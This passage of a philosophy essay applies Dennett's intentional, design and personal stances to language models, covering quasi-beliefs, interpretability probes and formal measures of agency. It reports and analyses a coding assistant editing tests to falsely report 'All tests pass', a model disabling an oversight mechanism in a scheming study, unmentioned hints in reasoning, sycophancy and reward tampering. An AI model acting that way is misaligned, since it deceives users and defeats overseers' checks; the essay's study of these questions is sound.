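Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-wants to cover the floor. Congdon objects that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would quasi-want to know more about the person typing, so the term misses what is different about a modern assistant. The objection is fair, but the two systems do differ in how much we can predict from their quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. We can predict from ELIZA's quasi-desire that it will ask another question, but hardly anything else. If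 an assistant quasi-believes that it is writing a program for Linux, we can expect it to choose particular commands, file paths and installation instructions, and to change them all when the user mentions Windows.

Congdon also points out that a model's quasi-beliefs will reverse at once if someone tells it to play a villain. A state that a single instruction can reverse looks more like a guess about what text fits the context than like a belief. Chalmers answers such worries by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. He thinks current models have this, though they may be too erratic to interpret in some areas.

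The villain example is less damaging than it seems, because a villain has to keep track of the right way to the hospital in order to send travellers the wrong way. The instruction to play a villain changes what the assistant seems to want and what it is willing to assert, but leaves much of its information about the world in place. So an observer who has seen an assistant in one role can be more confident about what it will know in another role than about what it will try to do.

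### The case for beliefs and desires

The practical argument for the intentional stance is that the physical and design stances are of limited use in predicting what a language model will do. Programmers can predict ordinary software because they wrote its instructions, but nobody wrote instructions for how a language model repairs an invoicing system. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the network could do it. A developer can't work out which file the assistant will open next from the aim of that training. It is more useful to know that the assistant is looking for the refund fault and has just read an error message about sales tax.

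For an interpretationist, this kind of usefulness can be enough for belief, but other philosophers require more. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) therefore assess language models against a range of existing theories, nearly all of which explain belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models' dispositions are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires.

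Goldstein and Levinstein draw part of their evidence about action from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but as responder it asked for less once it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can reason about other players. The result is less clear as evidence about whether a model's preferences are stable. A person who has played the responder may become more generous too, but the same shift could appear in a model simply because talk of fair shares in the first game made similar talk more likely in the second.

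Coding agents provide better evidence because they pursue a goal over many steps. They break a job into parts, work across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to do what the user asked and an intention to follow the current plan. But they give three reasons for doubt: the user sets the goal, the agent normally remembers nothing from one session to the next, and its behaviour depends on a mix of influences from training and its instructions, with no clear order of priority.

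Goals that come from someone else and a short memory don't seem to rule out belief. New employees get most of their goals from a manager, and someone with severe amnesia can believe things for the length of a conversation. It is more of a problem for an interpretationist if an agent's apparent goals change whenever somebody rewords the instructions, because then no single set of desires will predict what it does.

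The philosopher Grace Helton argues that we have a belief only if we are able to change it when the evidence against it is strong, because we ought to change it then and can't be obliged to do what we are unable to do. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it might seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation, since they often answer a question better after seeing a few examples and can take corrections into account. On this view, a model could have temporary beliefs that respond to reasons, as well as stored information that doesn't.

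Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, for an interpretationist, language models' use of new names is evidence that they have beliefs, desires and intentions. All the information in a library comes from the people who wrote the books. If language models were like libraries, the names in their output would refer to things only because human authors had already used those names. In one of the paper's cases, however, a model uses the invented name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. The easiest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to him, which also lets us predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Someone who thinks intentions need consciousness can accept this prediction without concluding that the model has intentions.

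According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue more directly in *Going Whole Hog* that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Critics will say that a model only appears to answer. How much this matters depends on whether belief is a surface property, as Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it is. On his account, believing there is milk in the fridge means having a certain pattern of dispositions, such as saying so when asked, going to the fridge for milk and feeling surprised if it isn't there, whatever mechanism lies behind them. But the pattern includes conscious experiences, such as surprise. A chatbot might fit much of the pattern and still lack those experiences, and then there may be no simple answer to whether it believes anything.

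### The case for restraint

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), is cautious because people learn language among others who share a world with them, and he thinks ordinary conversation makes sense only against that background. A bare model given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" will probably produce "Neil Armstrong", and given "Twinkle twinkle" it will probably produce "little star". We read the first as a historical fact and the second as a line from a nursery rhyme, but Shanahan argues that the model is doing the same thing in both cases, producing words that are likely to come next.

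Goldstein and Levinstein, much like Marks and colleagues, answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. The chess computer in the Game of Life also does only one thing at the level of cells, but it still plays chess. Shanahan separates the core model from the larger systems built around it, and his argument is much stronger for the core model. If a user asks which of the two sentences states a fact, an assistant can easily pick the one about Armstrong.

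A cautious interpreter might still credit the assistant with a single desire, to say whatever suits the conversation, and with no opinions about the Moon. This works quite well for small talk but less well for an agent that has to find a fault in somebody's files, because what suits the conversation then depends on their contents.

### Scheming and signing apes

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs in the first few years, and when she saw a swan for the first time, she signed "water bird". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) retells the story as a warning to researchers who study scheming in AI, which the paper defines as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

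The excitement about apes faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of requests for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace suggested that the chimpanzees had simply learned that signing a lot would bring the treat sooner.

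This explanation still takes the intentional stance, because it credits Nim with wanting an orange and expecting that signs will help him get it. The mistake was ascribing a grasp of grammar to him when a desire for fruit would have predicted the same signs.

People who say that a model is scheming may be ascribing just as much to it. On Summerfield and colleagues' analysis, the claim can imply that the model has goals that people didn't intend, pursues them without instructions, knows that people would object and hides what it is doing. In one study they discuss, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then came across information that its developers wanted something different. In some cases, it took an unethical action, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, to achieve its goal. The model may have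 been trying to outwit its developers, or it may just have been following very emphatic instructions. To find out which, researchers would need to repeat the test without the emphasis. The result shows that the model is capable of this behaviour, but it is little evidence of how likely the behaviour is when nobody has told the model to pursue a goal at all costs.

Another experiment gave models multiple-choice questions along with a hint, such as an answer hidden in the data. The hint often made a model change its answer, but its written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Some readers took this as a sign of deception, which would require the model to know that the hint changed its answer and to want to conceal it. A more modest explanation is that the written reasoning is an incomplete record of what produced the answer. The percentages alone don't show which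 explanation is right.

Summerfield and colleagues were judging studies published by mid-2025, and they think AI systems could scheme in theory. They call for control conditions, clearer theories and an end to *unwarranted* mental language. The case of Nim, the chimpanzee taught to sign, suggests judging whether such language is warranted by asking if simpler beliefs and desires would have predicted the same behaviour.

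### Hallucination, sycophancy and reward

If a lawyer asks an assistant for a precedent, it may cite a court case that doesn't exist, an error called hallucination. The obvious explanations from the intentional stance, that the assistant believes the case is real or that it is lying, don't fit well if the lawyer asks again in a new conversation and gets a different invented case. Someone who believed in the first case would cite it again, and a liar would need a motive.

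The design stance is more helpful here. Pre-training teaches a network to continue text plausibly, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that it puts no direct pressure on the network to represent the truth. At this point in a legal argument, the plausible continuation is a citation. If the training documents often discuss a relevant case, its name will be both plausible and correct. If they rarely mention one, the network can still produce a plausible citation. The lawyer should therefore expect more invented citations on obscure points of law than on famous ones.

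The design stance assumes that a thing works as it was designed to, but an AI legal assistant has two designs. When it invents a convincing court case, the network is doing what pre-training shaped it to do, but the product is failing at the job its makers sell it for. Anyone who takes the design stance towards the assistant has to say which purpose they have in mind.

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Developers often train assistants on ratings of their answers, and if raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the training will favour agreement. The intentional stance is good for predicting this behaviour too. If we treat a sycophantic assistant as wanting to please, we will expect it to praise a weak business plan and to give up a correct answer when the user objects. But developers who take the design stance can see that they need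 to change the ratings. Sycophancy can also affect what users believe about an assistant. Congdon reports that after the release of a particularly sycophantic version of GPT-4o in early 2025, many more users came to think they had awakened a new being with its own name and personality.

An assistant's sycophancy doesn't show that it wants high ratings, or reward of any kind. During training, one program scores the network's answers and another adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This can happen without the network ever representing the score. Suppose a trainer gives a guide dog a biscuit each time it stops at a kerb. The dog may come to want biscuits, or to want to please the trainer, or it may just get into the habit of stopping at kerbs. These all look the same in training, but a dog that wants biscuits might not stop at the kerb if it saw an open bag of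 them across the road.

Training could produce an assistant that agrees with people because it wants reward, or one that merely has a habit of agreeing. We should expect only the first to look for other ways to get reward, such as tampering with the program that keeps the score. To tell them apart, a developer has to test the assistant in circumstances where the two would behave differently, or look for evidence inside the network.

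### Looking inside the network

Predicting a chatbot's reply from the physical stance would mean tracking electrons through the chips, which nobody does. The closest practical approach is interpretability research, which studies a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

In a well-known example, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game played on 64 squares, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. In another test, they left out all the training games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, and the model did just as well in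 those games as in the others.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore altered the activations to encode a different board, and the model's moves changed to fit it. Goldstein and Levinstein regard such effects as evidence that a model's representations help produce its behaviour.

This research looks inside the machine, but it belongs more to the design stance than the physical stance, because it asks how the network does its job. The researchers could ignore the hardware, since the network could run on different chips with the same results. They also took a step towards the intentional stance when they said that a pattern of activations represents a black disc on a certain square. They checked this claim much as Dennett's observer would, by asking which moves would make sense for a player with that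 information.

Research like this also helps show whether a system works like Ned Block's machine, which stores every answer in advance. Nanda and colleagues (2023) followed a network as it learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method and discarded the memorised answers, so it could do new sums accurately. A few conversations with a chatbot couldn't show so clearly whether it had memorised its answers or learned a general method.

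But a representation isn't necessarily a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even minds with beliefs have other kinds of representations, and that beliefs have their own standards of correctness. If a beach is full, someone who believes it is empty is mistaken, but someone who daydreams about it being empty is not. Showing that the Othello model believes a square is black therefore requires finding the pattern that represents a black square and also showing that this pattern functions as a belief.

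*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method for taking that further step. Researchers would first specify what beliefs, desires and intentions each do, then look for an internal state that plays exactly one of these roles. The paper argues that what it calls ecological worries undermine the method in typical cases, and concludes that interpretability also needs behaviour.

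It can also be hard to say whose state the researchers have found. Keeling and Street report work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found internal patterns that correspond to emotions. Each pattern reflects the emotion relevant at that point in the text. It doesn't by itself track the emotions of the user or the assistant through the conversation, though the model may be able to do so by looking back at earlier points. A pattern for anger therefore doesn't show that the assistant is angry, since it may reflect the anger in a letter the user has pasted in. Interpretability can support or undermine an ascription of beliefs or emotions, but someone still has to decide what to ascribe them to.

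### What the developer can find out

The developer whose customers got the wrong refunds can use the design stance to predict when the assistant is likely to weaken tests again, and can often use the intentional stance to predict which repair it will try next.

The stances are also useful for explaining what happened, especially in combination. The developer could tell the assistant that the tests are correct and run the job again. If someone could find an internal state that encodes "these tests are wrong", the developer could also use interpretability to alter that state and see whether the assistant still edits the tests. A small firm usually can't use interpretability this way, because many AI companies don't give customers access to the network itself.

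The stances are less useful for explaining what "All tests pass" means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the report has no literal meaning, which is hard to accept when a developer has just relied on it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention an alternative from Mandelkern and Linzen, that a model's words can have meaning because the model belongs to our linguistic community, whatever its psychology. That would explain how the report can mislead even if the assistant intends nothing. But the developer can't learn how that community uses such reports from an accurate list of the assistant's quasi-beliefs.

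The stances leave a similar gap when we evaluate what an assistant did. The design stance lets us say that a thing has malfunctioned, and the intentional stance lets us say that an agent has been irrational. But an assistant could do exactly what its training favoured, choose the most efficient way to get forty passes, and still have wronged the customers. The stances can help to establish whether it knew that the tests were right, which affects how we judge the edit, but they don't tell us that weakening a test to get a pass is wrong.

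As for holding the assistant answerable, the developer could predict its apology just as confidently if it recognised no obligation to explain itself.

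## Formal tests of whether a system is best treated as an agent

So far the developer has had to judge which stance suits the coding assistant. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to express that kind of judgement mathematically. They start from Dennett's idea of predicting a system by treating it as an agent, and mostly work with very simple cases, such as a mouse choosing between two squares.

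### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description gives a rule for reacting to inputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description gives a goal and leaves the observer to work out how to reach it. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the network in the Go program AlphaGo, a device description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description is that it wants to win. The comparison leaves out Dennett's design stance.

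The observer gives the two descriptions equal chances at the start, then uses Bayes' rule to favour whichever made the observed moves more probable:

P(agent | x, y) = A / (A + D)

Here x is what the system has sensed, y is the moves it has made, A is the probability of those moves if the system is an agent, and D is their probability if it is a device. As the observer doesn't know the agent's goal, A is an average over the candidates:

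A = sum over goals u of w(u) × P(y | x, u)

The weight w(u) is the observer's prior probability for goal u, and P(y | x, u) is the probability that an agent with that goal would make those moves. D is a similar average over possible devices. At each step, the agent picks a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, its error rate.

Suppose a system makes eight moves on a grid, where it can go up, down, left or right. Each is the single best move towards the same goal, which is one of 16 that were equally likely beforehand. An agent with an error rate of 0.1 makes eight best moves in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Dividing by 16, because the observer didn't know the goal in advance, gives the agent hypothesis a score of about 0.027. (This ignores any small contribution from the other 15 goals.) A device that moves at random would make the same eight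 moves with probability (1/4)⁸, or about 0.000015. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore about 1,760 to 1. If one of the eight moves had been a mistake, the odds would have been about 65 to 1.

Now suppose all eight moves went right. The observer should also consider devices that always move in one direction. There are four, so the one that always moves right gets a prior probability of 1/4, and it makes the eight moves with certainty. Its score of 0.25 is about nine times the agent's 0.027. But an agent whose goal lies far to the right would have made the same moves, so watching it go further right won't distinguish it from the device. The observer has to change the situation, for instance by moving the goal to the other side. An agent will then probably go left, which the device never does.

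Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. The devices could react only to the square in front and their last move, but this still allowed about 280 trillion different rules. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
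| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route got higher odds of agency than the direct one because its balloon was much harder to reach. So the odds measure how much evidence of agency a path provides, not how well the system pursued its goal. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The odds favored a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but overwhelmingly favored an agent if the observer allowed for an occasional change.

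### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to criticise Orseau and colleagues' test, which considers only what a system actually does and so might wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

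They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It decides to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p, and slips to the opposite side with probability 1 − p. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

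When p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, this is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for trying to go left. If experimenters change q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will try to go left. It should also try to go left if they keep q at 0.9 but make the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25.

Such experiments can also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenters decide whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

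Oddly, this definition implies that a thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, whereas designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts to such changes, but the finished policy generally doesn't.

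A language model's weights are fixed after training too, but it can respond to new information during a conversation. Suppose the developer tells the coding assistant that a second, hidden set of tests will check the refunds, so editing the visible tests will no longer get the work accepted. If the assistant then repaired the code instead, it would have adapted to a change in what its actions achieve. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses Kenton and colleagues' definition as the basis for its notion of "functional agency", which concerns how a system functions, not whether it has experiences.

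Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds exactly the right agents, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose optimally in every situation, and the experimenters must be able to change how each part of the world works and let the agents learn of the change. Under weaker assumptions, the method can still find agents, but it may also identify some that aren't there.

### How much a goal helps prediction

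MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace this yes-or-no answer with a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They object that the result in *Discovering Agents*, which two of them also worked on, depends on how the researcher sets up the model. The same mouse counts as an agent if the model includes separate variables for the rules that govern the ice and the cheese, but not if it omits them.

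Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and heads for it 80 per cent of the time. The observer writes the supposed goal as a utility function U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The observer then needs to predict how a mouse would behave if it pursued this goal imperfectly. Many ways of behaving would earn the same average utility. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random of them, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single choice, this gives

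Q(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / sum over all options d′ of exp(β × U(d′, s))

where Q(d | s) is the predicted probability of option d, s is what the mouse senses, U(d, s) is the utility it can expect from that option, and exp is the exponential function. The number β describes how reliably the mouse picks the better option. If β is zero, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it almost always chooses well. The goal-directedness score is then

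MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log Q(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of options, log is the natural logarithm, and the average is over what the system actually does. If there are several choices, the observer adds up the terms in brackets, and U has to allow for later choices as well.

The best β for this mouse is log 2, which predicts that it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives log(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

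MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for an agent that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger goal can be reached in more ways and reaching it is therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. They then had a program search for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, and the score stayed above 30 for every goal size. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour very well.

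*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises behavioural measures because a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, for example, these measures can't distinguish looking for cheese from wandering at random. This is a serious problem because people often look for things that aren't there. Someone searching their flat for keys they left on a train has a goal, but we can see this only by considering where they think the keys are.

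### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave the real environment out altogether. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. The observer then imagines a world W for the system to act in, with a signal that marks success. W represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants. The observer may attribute W to a system with policy π if no other policy π′ would do better there:

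P(at least one success | π, W) ≥ P(at least one success | π′, W)

For the person searching the flat, W could be a world in which the keys are under the sofa.

Many attributions pass this test. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that any policy without randomness is the single best policy for some imagined world, such as one where the system can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. A falling stone, for example, is perfectly rational if its goal is to fall exactly as stones fall. Random behaviour has trivial interpretations too, such as a world in which success is certain whatever the system does.

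McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and regard it as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. If every system is optimal for some goal, then being optimal for some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. But Orseau and colleagues' test has a defence, because it penalises an observer who considers too many goals. If the observer of the eight moves allowed a separate goal for every possible path ("make exactly these moves"), there would be 65,536 equally likely goals instead of 16, and the agent hypothesis would predict the moves no better than the hypothesis of random movement. A goal counts as evidence of agency only if the observer could have described it fairly briefly in advance, much as Dennett's real patterns require a description shorter than the full record.

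This makes the result depend on the observer's list of goals and the weight given to each, and the mathematics doesn't supply the right list. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which of the permitted attributions is better or more natural. They suspect that the answer involves the limits on what real agents can remember and compute. Even then, two attributions might do equally well, as Dennett accepted for rival interpretations of a person.

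Their work also shows why beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose you want a friend to receive at least one invitation, and you are 90 per cent sure that she still lives at her old address. You post an invitation there but cannot tell whether it arrived. If she still lives there, she already has it, so a second invitation can matter only if she has moved, and it makes sense to send it to the new address. An observer who saw only the second letter would conclude that you thought she had moved.

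McGregor and colleagues prove in general that if an attribution fits a system now, the observer can keep it fitting by updating it on what the system senses and does, and on the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has.

### Language models with blocks and mazes

Choosing the goal is especially difficult with language models. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions if the observer allows enough utility functions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. For the coding assistant, the developer would have to choose an outcome beyond the text, such as correct refunds. Calculating MEG also requires running different policies in the environment and may be impractical for large problems.

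Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R₁ is the best average result the model's abilities allow. For example, if random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the model builds one of 17 cm, and its abilities would allow 18 cm, then GD is 2/3. A weak model can score 1 by making full use of its abilities, although its tower may be short.

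In one task, the models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, and repeating the measurements helped because they were unreliable. The researchers had each model estimate the height of a single block, then used its errors to simulate the towers it should have been able to build. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Many measured too little when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best.

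All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. It is also somewhat unclear what the scores measure. Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as unwillingness to use an ability, but a model might measure carefully when told to and still fail to notice during a larger task that it needs to measure. That looks more like a missing ability than a lack of motivation.

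Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through mazes drawn in text. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A device that always moves right would have failed many of these mazes.

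When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75 per cent were towards the key. These moves fit three explanations: the model wanted the key, it wrongly believed it would need the key, or keys and mazes go together in its training data. If the cause was a false belief, telling the model that the key opens nothing should stop it from going after the key.

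Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's activations, as other researchers had done with Othello. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. So a move that is wrong for the real maze may be sensible given the model's map, but a score based only on behaviour would count it against the model's goal-directedness.

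### Prediction, trust and blame

It is disputed whether a high score on one of these tests shows that a system is an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, and that behaviour can easily mislead us about what is going on inside a system. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies to a similar doubt that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents.

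As with quasi-beliefs, we can make predictions without settling this dispute. If a system has made eight moves towards the same goal, it is reasonable to expect that the ninth will be towards it too. This prediction is less reliable in new circumstances, because a goal that predicts a system's behaviour well in one situation may fail to do so in another, as MacDermott and colleagues warn.

Trust requires more than predictability. On MEG, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it, because the position of the cheese predicts both mice's behaviour perfectly. An assistant that always got refunds wrong would score as high for the goal of correct refunds as one that always got them right. MacDermott and colleagues mention that systems that reliably act against a goal could be given a negative score. That still wouldn't protect a developer who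 measured the wrong goal, because an assistant very strongly directed towards passing the tests may edit them. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on goal-directedness being only partial, as with the principle that it is good to make money but not by fraud.

To blame the assistant, we would also need reason to think it can recognise that it did wrong, and none of these tests measures that. A chess engine would score very highly for trying to win, but nobody thinks it owes its opponents an explanation. Kenton and colleagues' test comes closest, because it checks whether a system changes what it does when it learns something new. But an assistant that stops editing tests once it hears about the hidden set may have learned only that editing no longer works. To find out whether it would also stop because editing is wrong, the developer would at least have to see what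 it does when it believes nobody will check.

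## Dennett's personal stance

In "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), Dennett described a stance he called the personal or moral stance, which adds moral commitment to the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a system as a person. Dennett didn't think that predicting a system's behavior by treating it as an agent settles whether anyone may blame it.

The personal stance presupposes the intentional stance because we blame people for what they do, not for what happens to their bodies. Puttergill (1997), in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, imagines that Josephine smashes a priceless Ming vase. If an epileptic seizure caused the movement, we explain it by what went on in her brain, and nobody blames her. If she smashed the vase because she couldn't own it and wanted nobody else to, we explain the act by her beliefs and desires, and we can ask whether she should have done it.

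One can take the intentional stance without taking the personal stance, as chess players do towards a computer. Strander's *Tropism and Equivocation* quotes Dennett's conclusion that the intentional stance is only "a precondition of any moral stance". The two stances are therefore logically distinct, and moral commitment requires a second decision. Wilson's *Functionalism and Moral Personhood* (1984) quotes Dennett's description of that decision as "just a choice, relative to ends and desires and not provably right or wrong".

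Dennett's main aim in 1973 was to show that science doesn't abolish responsibility. Responsibility seems threatened because, if a mechanism in the brain fully explains a movement, any explanation by beliefs and desires might be false. He discusses a wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of its burrow, leaves it there and goes in to check the burrow. If someone meanwhile moves the cricket a few inches, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and checks again, and it never learns to skip the check. As Strander explains, Dennett accepts that any mechanism, including a human brain, must have such blind spots. But the wasp seems mindless because its routine is so simple. If a scientist needed twenty volumes of fine print to describe how a man's behaviour is controlled, the man could still be rational, though imperfectly.

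Puttergill objects that when we blame someone, we want them to be ultimately responsible for what they did, and they aren't if earlier events caused everything they did. This is a serious objection to Dennett's view of free will. But if human brains are mechanisms too, the objection applies to people as much as to machines, so it doesn't help us decide which of them to blame.

### Six conditions

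If moral commitment were only a choice, someone could choose to blame a toaster. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett gives six conditions that he thinks a being must meet to be a person in the moral sense, with rights and responsibilities:

1. It is rational.
2. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
3. Others take a certain stance towards it.
4. It can reciprocate that stance.
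5. It can communicate in words.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which philosophers often call self-consciousness.

The first three conditions form a group because they all belong to the intentional stance. Each later condition depends on the ones before it. A potted ivy that "seeks" the light meets only the first three, and those only to a very small degree.

For Dennett, a stance can help to make something a person. This may seem odd, since a stone doesn't become heavier because people treat it as heavy. Dennett compares being a person with being chic. Chic people are simply those whom other self-declared chic people consider chic. He thinks being a person is something like this, but also requires meeting the other conditions. If it didn't, he thinks we would have to reconsider why we care about it so much.

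Treating someone as a person doesn't mean treating them well. Dennett cites Thomas Nagel's remark that extreme hostility is compatible with treating someone as a person. He also cites Dwight Van de Vate's remark that murder, unlike some forms of manslaughter, involves treating the victim as a person.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A being can reciprocate only if it can take the intentional stance itself. It therefore needs higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires. Dennett counts the levels:

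- **First order.** Fido the dog wants his supper and believes that begging will get it. He needn't have any opinion about what his master thinks. For all Fido knows, his master is a supper machine that begging switches on.
- **Second order.** A bird that nests near the ground pretends to have a broken wing and so lures a predator away. She wants the predator to believe that she is injured.
- **Third order.** A man who asks a friend to shut the window intends her to recognise that he wants her to shut it.

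The bird acts on instinct and doesn't reason about foxes. Dennett still counts her as a second-order system, because the only way to explain why the trick evolved is by its effect on what predators believe. That makes reciprocity rather easy to achieve, even though the bird and the fox clearly haven't reached a mutual understanding.

The third level comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what speakers mean by what they say. Dennett imagines leaving out some china that his daughter has broken, so that his wife will see it. He wants her to believe something about their daughter, but the plan would work just as well if she never realised he was involved, so he hasn't *told* her anything. Telling someone something requires that they recognise what the speaker is trying to do, so Dennett concludes that genuine reciprocity needs third-order intentions.

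It is easy to ascribe too high a level of intentionality. Peter Ashley wrote to Dennett about his dog, who wanted the chair he was sitting in. She went to the front door and scratched at it, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have intended him to believe that she wanted to go out. But if he always came when she scratched, she might only have learned that scratching makes him get up. Dennett would have been more impressed by a new trick, such as growling suspiciously at the window.

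In 1976 Dennett denied that people communicated with computers in Grice's sense, because a programmer writing in Fortran didn't need the machine to recognise her intentions. He left open whether later computers might be different. A developer who asks a coding assistant in plain English to fix the refunds does rely on it to work out what she means.

### Asking oneself for reasons

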